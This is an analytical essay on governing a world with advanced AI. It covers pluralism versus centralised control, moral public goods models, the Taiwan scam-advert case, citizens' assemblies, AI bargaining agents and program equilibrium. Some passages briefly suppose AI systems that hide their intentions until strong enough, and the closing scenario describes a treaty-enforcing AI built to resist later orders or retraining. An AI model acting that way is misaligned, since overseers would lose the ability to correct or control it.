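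Suppose two states are equally strong and stopping a missile costs three times as much as building one. If each spends at least three quarters of its military budget on defence, neither can get through. But if interceptors look like missiles, a state that builds many of them for protection will alarm its rival, which may respond by building more missiles. Verification removes this problem without making defence cheaper. The cheaper attack is relative to defence, the more precise verification has to be. If defence cost ten times as much as attack, each state would have to limit its spending on attack to about 9% of its budget instead of 25%, so inspectors would need to notice much smaller violations.

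Some attacks may be so cheap to launch that no defensive budget could cover them. Drexler proposes stopping them before they begin. Even if nobody could stop an engineered pandemic once it started, AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and intervene before anyone made the pathogen. He concedes that this capability immediately suggests dystopia.

### The price of suppressing competitors

Carlsmith faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. To stop locust-like values from winning, others might have to forbid anyone to create agents with those values, or limit population growth, military power, technological progress and the settlement of space. He finds this frightening, and compares it to the Greek god Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

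Carlsmith isn't sure that such control is possible. It would require great foresight, and the controllers would have to prevent conflicts and changes of values among themselves. Selection also happens at many levels, among firms and ideas as well as states, and he doesn't know whether they would have to stop all of it. If they succeeded, the result might still be much worse than what its supporters had in mind. He mentions totalitarianism, incompetence and an end to experiment and learning.

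An uncontrolled future might not be worthless. Competitors that spread like locusts would need great intelligence to build spaceships and keep up with one another, and consciousness might come with it. Carlsmith is more doubtful that competition would preserve kindness to the weak. He thinks a world of unlimited competition could plausibly be bad enough that people shouldn't simply accept it. He concludes that the best futures probably require constraining competition a good deal, despite the risks, and he seemed to accept a comparison with what liberal democracies already do with capitalism.

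Liberal democracies mostly regulate what people do, but a coalition against locusts would have to worry about what others want, and it has no way to check values as reliably as it can count weapons. A locust surrounded by stronger neighbours would have good reason to behave like them until it was strong enough to stop pretending. To catch it early, the coalition might have to inspect minds and decide which ones were dangerous, and whoever made those decisions could eliminate ordinary rivals by declaring them dangerous too.

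## The case for keeping power and values plural

A coalition that tried to suppress dangerous values would have to trust its own judgement of which values are dangerous. Pluralists would rather give nobody the power to decide which values to suppress. They argue that scattered groups know things no central authority can know, that communities can manage shared resources without a ruler, that a variety of values protects against moral mistakes, and that people with different values can trade with each other. AI weakens some of these arguments much more than others.

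### Knowledge that no centre has

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against having a planning board run an economy by setting prices and production targets. The board would need to know which lorries were about to travel half empty and which warehouses had spare stock. Millions of people each hold a few such facts, many of which soon go out of date, and they often can't put what they know into words. Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to people who know the local circumstances. In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Tang applies similar reasoning to values, arguing that no small group of researchers can work out what good behaviour by an AI would mean in every society.

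Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, think AI undercuts Hayek's argument. They model a head office with two local managers, such as a café chain with two branches, and ask who should own the branches. A manager who owns her café works harder at learning the neighbourhood's tastes, because she would keep the benefit if she fell out with head office. A head office that owns both can make their decisions fit together. Write *λ* for the factor by which central direction multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and *α* for the share of that value (without the multiplier) that she could realise alone. Central ownership is then sure to produce more if:

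$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

If she could realise a fifth of the value alone, coordination would have to raise the value of her effort by more than 60%.

This holds only if head office can get hold of what she knows. If her knowledge stays in her head, a café is useless without her, and the model favours local ownership, as Hayek did. AI changes this by turning local knowledge into data that anyone can copy. It also relaxes a limit on attention. If there are *N* branches and head office can keep track of only *K* of them, the condition becomes:

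$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

With 100 branches and the same *α*, a head office that can follow ten branches needs coordination to make effort about twelve times as valuable, while one that can follow all 100 needs it to make effort only about 20% more valuable.

Some firms centralized decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that these trends may not predict what stronger AI will do. They also list factors that could keep decisions local, such as rare situations with little data, unusual personal tastes, and long-distance signal delays, but expect these to matter in a shrinking share of the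 economy.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument is convincing for stock control, but it doesn't justify a single planner for the whole economy, because four large chains would still plan separately. Copying also works in both directions, so AI could give a small town as good a planner as a head office has, although they still expect central planning to do better where decisions depend heavily on one another. Their model also compares total output, leaving out who receives it and who could dismiss a head office that served its own interests.

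It is also harder to learn what people value than what they buy. People often find out what they want by trying things, and they have reason to lie to a central authority that might use their answers against them. Hayek's argument is therefore stronger for letting people choose how they live than for letting them run their own supply chains. Even for choices about how to live, it shows only that a wise ruler would delegate, which a singleton could do.

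### Communities that govern what they share

Elinor Ostrom disputed a different claim, that people who share a resource will ruin it unless a government or a private owner takes charge. Her counterexamples include the fishers of Alanya and the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the common pasture than they could feed through the winter. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared arrangements that had lasted, some for centuries, with others that had failed, and found eight features that the lasting ones tended to share. The last column below compares these features with the position of the companies and states building the most advanced AI.

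| Principle | What it requires | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | People know who may use the resource and where it ends | New developers can enter, and copied models can spread |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits and duties suit the place | Conditions change with each generation of models |
| A say for users | Most people under the rules can help change them | Most people affected have no say |
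| Monitoring | Monitors are users or answer to them | Large data centres are hard to hide, but new algorithms are not |
| Graduated penalties | A first offence costs little and later ones cost more | The first serious breach could be the last |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Users can get a quick local hearing | No court covers all the developers |
| Freedom to organise | Governments let users make their own rules | Competition law can obstruct agreements between companies |
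| Nested layers | Large systems build on smaller ones | National regulators exist, but little connects them |

The evidence for these principles is fairly good. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found that most supported the principles, though they suggested splitting some of the principles in two. But Ostrom's main cases each lay within one country and involved between 50 and 15,000 people, who depended heavily on the resource and could usually see what their neighbours were doing. In a 1999 article in *Science*, she and four colleagues explained why global resources would be harder to manage. There are far more parties, they have less in common, change is faster, and international agreements usually need everyone's consent. And because there is only one Earth, people can't ruin a global resource and apply the lesson to the next one, as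 they can with a fishery.

Graduated penalties show the problem most clearly. A fisher who takes someone else's spot might get a scolding the first time and lose his place if he keeps doing it. This works because a village can survive many small offences and learns from them whom to trust. If plex is right that a single large defector could be enough to lose everything, starting with a scolding would be too dangerous. Ostrom's cases refute the idea that cooperation always needs a ruler, but for AI they are most useful for harms that are small, visible and repeated.

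### Insurance against moral error

Past societies confidently defended slavery, and present ones are probably making mistakes that later generations will find shocking. If the whole world adopts one set of values, everyone will share the mistakes in it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that different "experiments of living" let people discover which ways of life are good.

Suppose any society has a 20% chance of going badly wrong. A unified world then has a 20% chance of losing everything. If the world is instead divided into ten equal communities that choose independently, the chance that all of them go wrong is about one in ten million, but the expected share of the world that goes wrong is still 20%. Variety lowers that share only if communities copy those that are doing better, or if people can leave the bad ones.

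Variety also makes it very likely that at least one of the ten communities goes wrong. With the same numbers, the chance is about 89%. This is a serious objection for anyone who thinks preventing terrible suffering matters more than achieving the best possible life. The suffering in one community that tortured its members, or created vast numbers of suffering minds, might outweigh a good deal of happiness elsewhere. Strong defences could stop outsiders from intervening, and the community's members might be unable to leave or might not want to.

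A pluralist can reply that communities should be free to differ only above a common minimum, such as a ban on torture and a right to leave. This is sensible, but somebody has to enforce the minimum, even against a community that sincerely rejects it. The insurance argument therefore supports many ways of life under a few firm rules, which is close to what both plex and Tang want.

Plurality also protects less against mistakes if everyone makes the same ones. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading AI models with survey respondents in 88 countries. Some of the models were more secular or more individualist than any of the societies surveyed. If a hundred communities all took moral advice from a few such models, they might be much less independent than they looked.

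### Gains from moral trade

People who disagree about morality can sometimes both do better by their own standards by making a deal, which Toby Ord calls *moral trade*. In his example, one person cares most about animals and another about poverty. The first gives money to the poor, and in return the second stops eating meat. AI agents might one day negotiate many such deals, but a singleton with one set of values would have nobody to trade with.

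Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) doubts that these gains would be very large. Imagine that one person owns a galaxy and wants it full of pleasure, while another owns a second galaxy and wants it full of freedom. Each could adjust their own galaxy to please the other at little cost. But even if both galaxies ended up almost perfect by both standards, each person would have only two good galaxies instead of one. To gain a hundredfold, a hundred owners would need a kind of society that was nearly ideal by all their standards, and there probably isn't one. (This assumes that each person values a second galaxy as much as the first. Trade does more for people who mainly want to avoid a few specific things.)

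Larger gains are possible if people also share some moral goals. A *moral public good* is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries, whether or not they benefit themselves. The economist Milton Friedman seems to have been the first to describe the idea, and Paul Christiano named it. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with happy civilisations that everybody likes, which Forethought calls "consensium". They value a galaxy of consensium only a thousandth as much as a galaxy of simulations of themselves, so anyone acting alone chooses the simulations. If they all switch, there are a million galaxies of consensium, which each person values a thousand times as much as the simulations they gave up.

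### A model with ten billion people

Forethought then adds ordinary needs. Each person's utility, or how well things go by their own lights, is:

$$u = \sqrt{x} + 0.025\,y + (5 \times 10^{-12})\,g$$

Here *x* is what the person spends on basics such as food and shelter, *y* is what they spend on simulations of themselves, and *g* is what the whole world spends on consensium. The square root means that each extra dollar of basics helps less than the one before. The other two terms are linear, so the trillionth dollar counts as much as the first. The world has $100 trillion and 10 billion people. Total spending depends on who holds the money and whether they can coordinate:

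| | Basics | Self-simulations | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler controls everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

An extra dollar spent on basics adds 1/(2√*x*) to a person's utility, where *x* is the number of dollars already spent on them. This falls to 0.025 at $400, and beyond that point a dollar spent on self-simulations adds more. A dollar spent on consensium adds only five trillionths, so the ruler buys none. If the money is divided equally, each person has $10,000 and still buys no consensium, spending $400 on basics and $9,600 on self-simulations.

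If everyone agrees to contribute equally, each dollar a person gives brings $10 billion of consensium, which adds 0.05 to that person's utility. This is twice what a dollar of self-simulations adds, so everyone stops buying self-simulations. It is also more than a dollar spent on basics adds after the first $100, so each person puts the remaining $9,900 into consensium.

The agreement raises everyone's utility from 260 to 505. But someone who lets everyone else pay and spends $10,000 on themselves gets about 755, because losing one contribution out of 10 billion barely changes the total. This creates a free-rider problem, in which everyone would vote for the scheme but prefer to be exempt from it.

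### Why Forethought prefers taxes

A voluntary contract might prevent free-riding by taking effect only if everyone signs, but then one stubborn or confused person can block it. If the contract needs only 90% of people to sign, each person may hold out in the hope that enough others will. Forethought works through a case with 1,000 people who value a dollar of consensium at 1% of a dollar spent on themselves. Each would pay $1 for something worth $9 to them, yet the contract has only about a 33% chance of going through. In a population of 100 million, the contract would almost never get enough signatures, even if each person paid $1 for a benefit worth $900 to them.

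Better technology might not help, because people who expected such a contract could alter themselves to stop caring about consensium, so that nobody would ask them to pay, and keep their money. If everybody did this, there would be no deal. Forethought has looked less closely at schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who has already paid, but thinks some version might work. For now, it prefers elected governments that can tax. It warns against both libertarian futures in which individuals completely control their resources and worlds of millions of independent communities that nobody can compel to contribute.

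This is an awkward result for coordination-based governance. In the example, people value self-simulations 5 billion times as much as consensium, so buying consensium is only worthwhile if at least 5 billion of them contribute. No existing country is nearly large enough. Several governments could each tax their own citizens and sign a treaty to spend the money on consensium, but each would be tempted to free-ride on the others. A single tax authority that no member could refuse would solve this, but it would also be close to a singleton. The model is therefore a better argument for giving many people a vote than for keeping many states independent. The conflict is milder if people are less self-centred. Forethought finds ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and at those ratios a city or a medium-sized country could be large enough.

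### Preferences that change the result

Whether dispersed power is better than a single ruler depends on how people's wants grow with their wealth. If each extra dollar of personal spending matters less than the last, a ruler may run out of personal wants and spend a lot on shared goods, while billions of people with smaller fortunes are still buying things for themselves. Dispersing power without coordination can then be worse than leaving it with one ruler. With coordination, dispersed power is better in most of the cases Forethought tried.

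Dividing power among more people doesn't always increase spending on shared goods. Suppose a world has $100 and ten people, each of whom wants exactly $1 for themselves and values a dollar of shared goods at a twentieth of that first dollar. A single ruler would keep $1 and spend $99 on shared goods. If all ten people shared power and agreed to give up their own dollar, they would get another $10 of shared goods, which each of them would value only half as much as the dollar they gave up. So they would each keep $1 and together spend $90 on shared goods.

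Some people may give a fixed fraction of their money to moral causes, regardless of what the money achieves. For them, neither coordination nor the distribution of power makes a difference. This may be the most realistic case, since donors today seldom give a larger share of their income when they learn that a charity can do more with each dollar. Forethought still thinks linear preferences are reasonably likely in the far future, because very rich people will have satisfied their other wants.

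A dictator might also fund shared goods because of *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, in which people treat their own choices as evidence of what similar minds elsewhere in the universe will choose. A dictator who reasoned this way could expect countless others to match each dollar. Nobody could free-ride, since deciding to do so would be evidence that the others would too. If this reasoning is sound and rulers follow it, both of which are very uncertain, the model gives little reason to spread power.

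Finally, agreement doesn't make something good. People might pool their money to punish wrongdoers excessively. They might also prefer to make deals within a smaller group. A nationalist who values the nation's benefit a hundred times as much as consensium would gain more from a deal with a billion compatriots than from one with all 10 billion people.

### Tang's programme

Tang's programme, developed with Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, draws on the political theorist Joan Tronto's ethics of care, which judges conduct by how well people look after the relationships they depend on. It has six principles. A chatbot that helps flood victims apply for emergency cash can illustrate them:

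- **Attentiveness:** the city finds out what people need, accepts voice notes in their own language, and shows them how it used their words.
- **Responsibility:** a named official promises to act and has to answer for the result.
- **Competence:** engineers test the system before anyone relies on it, and give it access only to what it needs.
- **Responsiveness:** people can appeal, and the city corrects the chatbot when it gets something wrong.
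- **Solidarity:** the chatbot works with other towns' systems under common rules, so that cooperating is easy.
- **Symbiosis:** the chatbot serves this city, and nobody designs it to expand for ever.

Tang calls the local AI stewards *Kami*, after the Shinto spirits that belong to a particular river or tree. A river's Kami would look after the river and have no reason to run the forest. Tang doesn't expect this restraint to arise by itself. Developers would limit each system's computing power and give it an expiry date, systems would join pacts against expansion, and any wider role would need a new democratic mandate. Communities would settle what they could locally and pass a decision upward only when it affected others. If a river's Kami and a farming district's Kami had competing claims to the same water, the people of the whole river basin would decide, and the body that convened them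 would not become a permanent ruler.

plex's objection, that bounded systems lose to unbounded ones, applies directly to this design. A pact against expansion is one more agreement that somebody has to enforce. Tang's programme also assumes that developers can make an individual AI do roughly what they intend. Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* presents the six principles as a complement to technical safety work, which it calls indispensable. What the programme adds is a way to find out what a community wants and to correct systems that ignore it.

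### Taiwan's scam advertisements

Tang's best-known evidence comes from Taiwan, where scammers were using fake videos of celebrities such as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to lure people into fraudulent investments. In March 2024, the government held an online citizens' assembly. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, officials texted 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies (under 1%). They chose a group of respondents that roughly matched the population by sex, age and region, and recruited some digital professionals directly.

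The 447 participants met in 44 small groups, where software managed the speaking order and prompted quieter members to talk. They read arguments for and against each proposal, put questions to eight experts, and answered the same survey before and after. Tang has said that the participants also mirrored the population in education, but about 88% had a college degree, a far higher share than in Taiwan as a whole.

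The assembly discussed AI and false information in general, including whether the government should regulate platforms or let them regulate themselves. After the discussion, support for heavy fines on large platforms that misused AI in ways that damaged the reliability of information fell by 4.4 points, to 85.5%. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell by 27.5 points, to 55.6%. Most participants already supported the fines before they deliberated, so deliberation didn't create that agreement. It seems to have helped more by showing which popular ideas people would still support after thinking about the difficulties.

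Taiwan's parliament passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act in July 2024. The law requires platforms to identify their advertisers, and Taipei Times (2024) reported fines of up to NT$25 million (about $780,000) for failing to remove a fraudulent advertisement within 24 hours of an official notice. In Tang's account, the assembly's proposals became law. The ministry more cautiously says that the assembly's results fit the cabinet's draft bill. Taiwan had also passed a law in 2023 that required platforms to verify financial advertisers. The assembly probably sped up the stricter law somewhat and gave it some legitimacy, but Taiwan might well have passed something similar without the assembly.

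Scam advertisements then became much rarer. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026) reports that its scans found about 388 high-risk investment advertisements a week in June 2026, compared with 77,484 in the worst week of 2024. Advertisements impersonating someone fell from 38,139 a week to about 670. Comparing with the worst week exaggerates the improvement, but a fall of 98–99% is still very large. Fraud as a whole fell much less. According to Taipei Times (2025), people reported an average of 19,000 cases a month in 2024 and 15,000 in July 2025, though reports of investment scams roughly halved.

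A Reuters investigation based on Meta's internal documents, which Carrier Management (2025) reprinted, helps explain what changed. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had asked for more time to comply with the 2023 law but then failed to satisfy regulators. Under the new rules, officials threatened to fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta hurried to verify its advertisers before the deadline. In its own tests, verification immediately cut scam advertisements by up to 29%, so much of the fall must have had other causes. The government also scanned advertisements with its own AI, and by July 2026 the public had helped it identify more than half a million pieces of fraudulent content.

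When Taiwan's rules blocked an advertiser, Meta's systems showed the same advertisements more often to people in other countries. Meta's staff concluded that verification would mostly relocate scams unless the company applied it worldwide. Taiwan had solved much of its own problem but made the problem slightly worse elsewhere, which international agreements are supposed to prevent.

The documents also describe a weakness in public monitoring. Meta learned that Japanese regulators were checking for scams by searching its public library of advertisements. Its staff worked out the most common searches, ran them repeatedly and deleted the scams they found, so the results looked better than the platform as a whole. Japan did not impose the verification rules Meta had feared. Meta says, correctly, that deleting scams from the library also removes them from its platforms, but regulators were using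 the searches to judge the advertisements they hadn't seen. Tang's proposed dashboards of social harm would give companies, and later AI systems, the same opportunity.

Taiwan's success is good evidence that ordinary people can help make sensible technology policy quickly, and that a country of 23 million can discipline one of the world's richest companies. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence. Scam victims notice when they lose money, officials can count the scam advertisements, and a government that gets its first law wrong can pass another, as Taiwan did between 2023 and 2024. Meta also wanted to keep its Taiwanese customers and could work out what disobedience would cost. A dangerous AI might be under development in a country that Taiwan has no power over, and could hide its intentions until it no longer needed anyone's permission. If it did irreversible harm, passing a better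 law afterwards would not undo it. The case is more relevant to the years before such an AI exists, when AI companies still need customers and governments can still learn from their mistakes.

### A citizens' assembly for the world

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, would extend this kind of deliberation to the whole world. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Noema, September 2026), she argues that a citizens' assembly could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. Its members would reflect humanity's diversity, and it would be independent of AI companies and national governments.

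Her Noema essay from the month before describes how the public could take part in stages. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. This could produce a draft set of principles within months. People would then discuss the draft with each other online, with AI moderators. Finally, national and local assemblies would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could approve, change or replace the earlier text. The United Nations would be the natural convener. If AI advanced too fast for the later stages, the world would at least have the draft.

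Landemore expects the principles to bind as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce them, but governments and campaigners would cite them, and breaking them would damage a country's reputation. She concedes that signatories violate the Declaration every day. She also expects countries that refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips and computing power. These penalties would put pressure on a country that has to import its chips, but little on the United States or its leading companies, which control much of the computing power and would have to impose the penalties on themselves.

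Companies could promise in advance to follow the assembly's decisions, but their record so far is discouraging. In 2023, Anthropic trained a model on principles chosen by about 1,000 Americans, and in some areas it was less biased than the company's standard model. But in January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that a small internal team had again written, with advice from a few outside experts and the model itself. Tech Policy Press' *Could a global citizens assembly rebalance the nationalist AI arms race* similarly argues that citizen deliberation on AI in general has lacked a realistic strategy for dealing with power.

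Landemore cites Ireland and France as proof that citizens' assemblies work, and the two countries also show why some assemblies' decisions take effect and others don't. In Ireland, an assembly recommended legalising abortion, the government put the question to a referendum, and voters changed the constitution in 2018. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' climate convention "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. Unlike the Irish recommendation, the French proposals were not put to a binding vote, so they depended on Macron's promise. There is no worldwide electorate or constitution that could give a global assembly's recommendations legal force.

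The nearest substitute would be for governments to commit themselves before they knew what the assembly would decide. They could agree by treaty, and write into their own laws, that a large enough majority in the assembly would trigger a pause in training the most capable models. Chip exporters and data-centre regulators would then have a legal duty to act. The assembly could also decide years ahead what evidence of danger should stop a training run, which would avoid having to gather people from every continent in the week the evidence appeared. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* similarly suggests that citizens could set limits on emergency powers in advance, so that officials could respond to a crisis quickly without deciding for themselves how far to go.

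The governments would still have to keep their word when stopping required large sacrifices, and each could repeal its law. An assembly could make backing out more embarrassing, especially if the public had followed its discussions and trusted the result. But Taiwan's assembly had the backing of a parliament and a regulator that could threaten fines larger than Meta's local profits. A global assembly independent of every government would have neither, unless the governments it was meant to restrain agreed to provide them.

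## Using AI to make agreements cheaper and more credible

A global assembly could not make governments keep their agreements, and many useful agreements are never made because the parties don't find each other or can't afford to negotiate. Some writers hope AI will make agreements so cheap to reach and so easy to enforce that independent parties can manage most shared problems without a ruler.

### Coase and the delivery truck

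The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict without a regulator. Suppose a delivery truck would save $4 by cutting through a residential street, where its fumes would do 5 cents' worth of harm to each of 40 households, or $2 in all. If the residents have a right to clean air, the truck's owner can pay them $3 in total, and everybody gains. If the fumes did $6 worth of harm, the $4 saving wouldn't cover it, and the truck would go the long way round. Giving trucks a right to pollute would make the residents poorer, since they would have to pay to keep a truck away, but the truck would take the same route in each case.

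Deals like this rarely happen because of *transaction costs*, the costs of finding partners, negotiating a deal and enforcing it. If settling with each household took $1 of somebody's time, the owner would spend $40 to save $4. Governments therefore use blunter rules, such as closing the street to all traffic at certain hours.

The truck example, though not its arithmetic, comes from Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, would give everyone an AI agent to bargain for them based on their preferences. In his example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma broadcasts a high price for bringing diesel fumes into the street. The truck's agent compares the prices along each route, then either pays a "clean air fee" or takes a detour. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, all the agents drop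 their prices at once, because their owners want her to get there. Software could hold the truck's payment in escrow and release it automatically, and a firm that cheated would get a bad reputation. If the firm still refused to pay, the residents could take it to court.

One resident might hold out for an absurd price. Krier's example of this problem is a developer who wants to put up an ugly building, but his remedies would also apply to the truck. The residents could form a bargaining club, in which each privately enters the least they would accept and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Anyone who habitually named high prices could owe a regular tax on the price they claimed. A group that blocked a project could owe compensation to everyone who would have gained from it.

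These remedies help, but less than he suggests. He says that exaggerating wouldn't raise anyone's payment, because all members of the club receive a common price. But in the example, a household that asked for $1.50 instead of 5 cents would raise the total from $2 to $3.45, which the truck's owner would still pay. Each household's equal share would then rise from 5 cents to almost 9 cents. The tax would discourage exaggeration, but it would also fall on the family whose child really does have asthma. And someone would need the authority to collect the tax, since a hold-out is unlikely to pay it voluntarily.

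### Unequal bargainers and powerful ones

A family that is short of cash may sell its clean air for a few cents, so the trucks could all end up on the poorest streets. Krier accepts that wealth affects what people will pay, and calls the initial allocation of rights a constitutional choice. He would start from existing law and let democracies change it. Some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, would go to a vote with equal weights, and poorer people could get vouchers for a good agent. He also imagines the agents of 10,000 residents instantly forming a coalition to name one price for a factory's emissions. This is probably his best answer, since poor neighbourhoods often lose today because they are unorganised. Vouchers would make poorer people equally skilled at bargaining, but they would still have less money to bargain with.

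The agents may not be equally skilled either. Krier expects good agents to become cheap, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But agents, unlike phones, have to outwit each other, and whoever pays for more computing power may get an agent that plans further ahead than its opponent. One reader of the essay worries that a stronger agent could fool the payment system, and that its owner could bribe whoever came to enforce the rules. Another notes that some friction is useful. For example, now that AI can write a tailored application for every vacancy, an application no longer shows that the applicant wants the job.

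The economist Daron Acemoglu raised a more basic problem. A ruler can promise not to seize what people gain from their deals, but no outside court can hold the ruler to that promise. Krier hopes that public prices and automated audits would make theft easier to see and more politically damaging. This could work where voters and judges can punish a ruler, but it would do much less against a government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes.

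Krier also concedes that nobody can bargain with a person who intends to release a pathogen. He wants the state to forbid such acts, define rights and enforce contracts, while AI agents handle most everyday conflicts. His proposal therefore shows how people could coordinate better under a government that already works. Rival states have no such government above them, so they would need some other way to make promises credible.

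### Ammann's coalitions and Forethought's designs

Nora Ammann builds on Krier's idea in search of a path between domination and competitive erosion. Her coalitions of people and AI systems would need three layers of infrastructure:

- Information: members understand the world and their own interests.
- Bargaining: they can find deals that benefit everyone involved.
- Trust: they have good reason to believe that others will do as they promised, without having to reveal all their secrets.

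The layers depend on each other. In the truck example, the two sides could not agree on a fee without a pollution sensor they both trusted. Ammann expects the gains from early deals to pay for better infrastructure and shared defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Each improvement would make the coalition harder to attack and more attractive to join, perhaps even for AI systems much more powerful than any person.

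Ammann grants that trade doesn't make people equal. If Alice starts with two units of resources and Bob with one, and both double their resources every year, Alice always has twice as much, but Bob is only a year behind her. This is a good answer to concerns about inequality if they want food and medicine, but a worse one if they both want the same land or if Alice might use her larger army. Ammann's plan also assumes that present alignment methods can produce trustworthy AI allies, that defence is fairly cheap, and that nobody gains a decisive advantage first.

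Forethought has sketched how some of the tools might work. An AI facilitator could interview between 3 and 300 people separately, identify where they agree, and revise its proposals until everyone could accept one. In a negotiation, each party would brief an AI delegate, which would ask about any preferences it was unsure of. The delegates would bargain through a neutral AI mediator. Each side could give the mediator confidential information, such as the worst offer it would accept, and the mediator would look for a deal without revealing it. An AI auditor could read an organisation's confidential files, answer only the questions that both sides had agreed on, and keep no copy.

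Forethought thinks AI facilitation is already fairly feasible. High-stakes negotiation would require better security than anyone can provide today, and AI delegates that served people's real interests instead of flattering them. Economists have proved that even a perfect mediator must sometimes either reward lying or miss deals that would benefit both sides. Forethought also warns that confidential deal-making could help companies fix prices and small groups plan coups.

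### Promises that software could keep

A cheap deal is of little use if one side will later want to break it. Suppose country A would have a 90% chance of conquering country B in a war that cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and letting A take over unless it came up ten. But if A lost the roll, it could attack anyway, which would raise its overall chance of taking over from 90% to 99%. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to agree to the roll. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it.

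Escrow solves the problem for money, because each side gives up control of its deposit before it has a reason to cheat. A country can't put its army in escrow unless its weapons are built to reject orders that would break the agreement. Software might also make promises credible by being open to inspection in a way that human minds are not. If A could show B exactly how its AI makes decisions, B could check that the AI would accept a losing roll.

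### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists study this idea with the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as Drexler's arms race. Two players would both gain by cooperating, but each is tempted to defect. In one version, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing whether to cooperate. The two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

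The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against every other program. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding even a harmless comment to one copy's code prevents this kind of cooperation.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, examined a more flexible program called FairBot. It looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as its logic is sound. Two FairBots might seem likely to wait for each other forever, but in fact they cooperate:

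1. If there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, the second will find it and cooperate. The same is true the other way round.
2. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both do cooperate. Call the statement that both cooperate *P*.
3. The logical system that the FairBots use can establish step 2 from their code alone. In other words, it can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true".
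4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that any such system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
5. The system can therefore prove *P*. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

In symbols, with □*P* for "*P* has a proof" and ⊢ for "the system proves", Löb's theorem is:

$$\text{if } \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } \vdash P$$

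Two FairBots cooperate, even though mutual defection might seem just as consistent, because they search for proofs of cooperation rather than proofs of defection. They can do this even if different people wrote them in different programming languages.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could exploit that program without risk. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but exploits programs that always cooperate.

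*Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the FairBot result a proof of concept, and today's neural networks lack most of what it requires. FairBot's code states its rule, whereas a neural network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted by training. As Assadi warned, such a system may not understand even its own code. Each side would also need to know that its opponent was really running the code it had read, and that nobody would replace that code later.

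Even ordinary code can be hard to analyse. In a 2013 tournament, programs received each other's source code, but according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the top finishers ignored their opponents' code because analysing it was so unreliable. Language models have since made this easier. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that they could write programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it. But ordinary programs are much easier to understand than another model's weights.

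Some cooperation may be possible without complete transparency. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) simulated Prisoner's Dilemmas in which each program had only partial information about its opponent, much as one AI might know only which company made another. More transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation when successful programs spread and unsuccessful ones died out.

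### An AI that enforces a treaty

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by a group of forecasters, imagines a bolder solution to the commitment problem. By 2028 the United States and China each have a superintelligent AI, and both are building robot armies. The two AIs design a third, Consensus-1, to replace them. In one version of the story, its overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty, even if people later give it other orders or try to retrain it. Factories make chips that can run only Consensus-1, and the two countries replace their old chips at the same pace.

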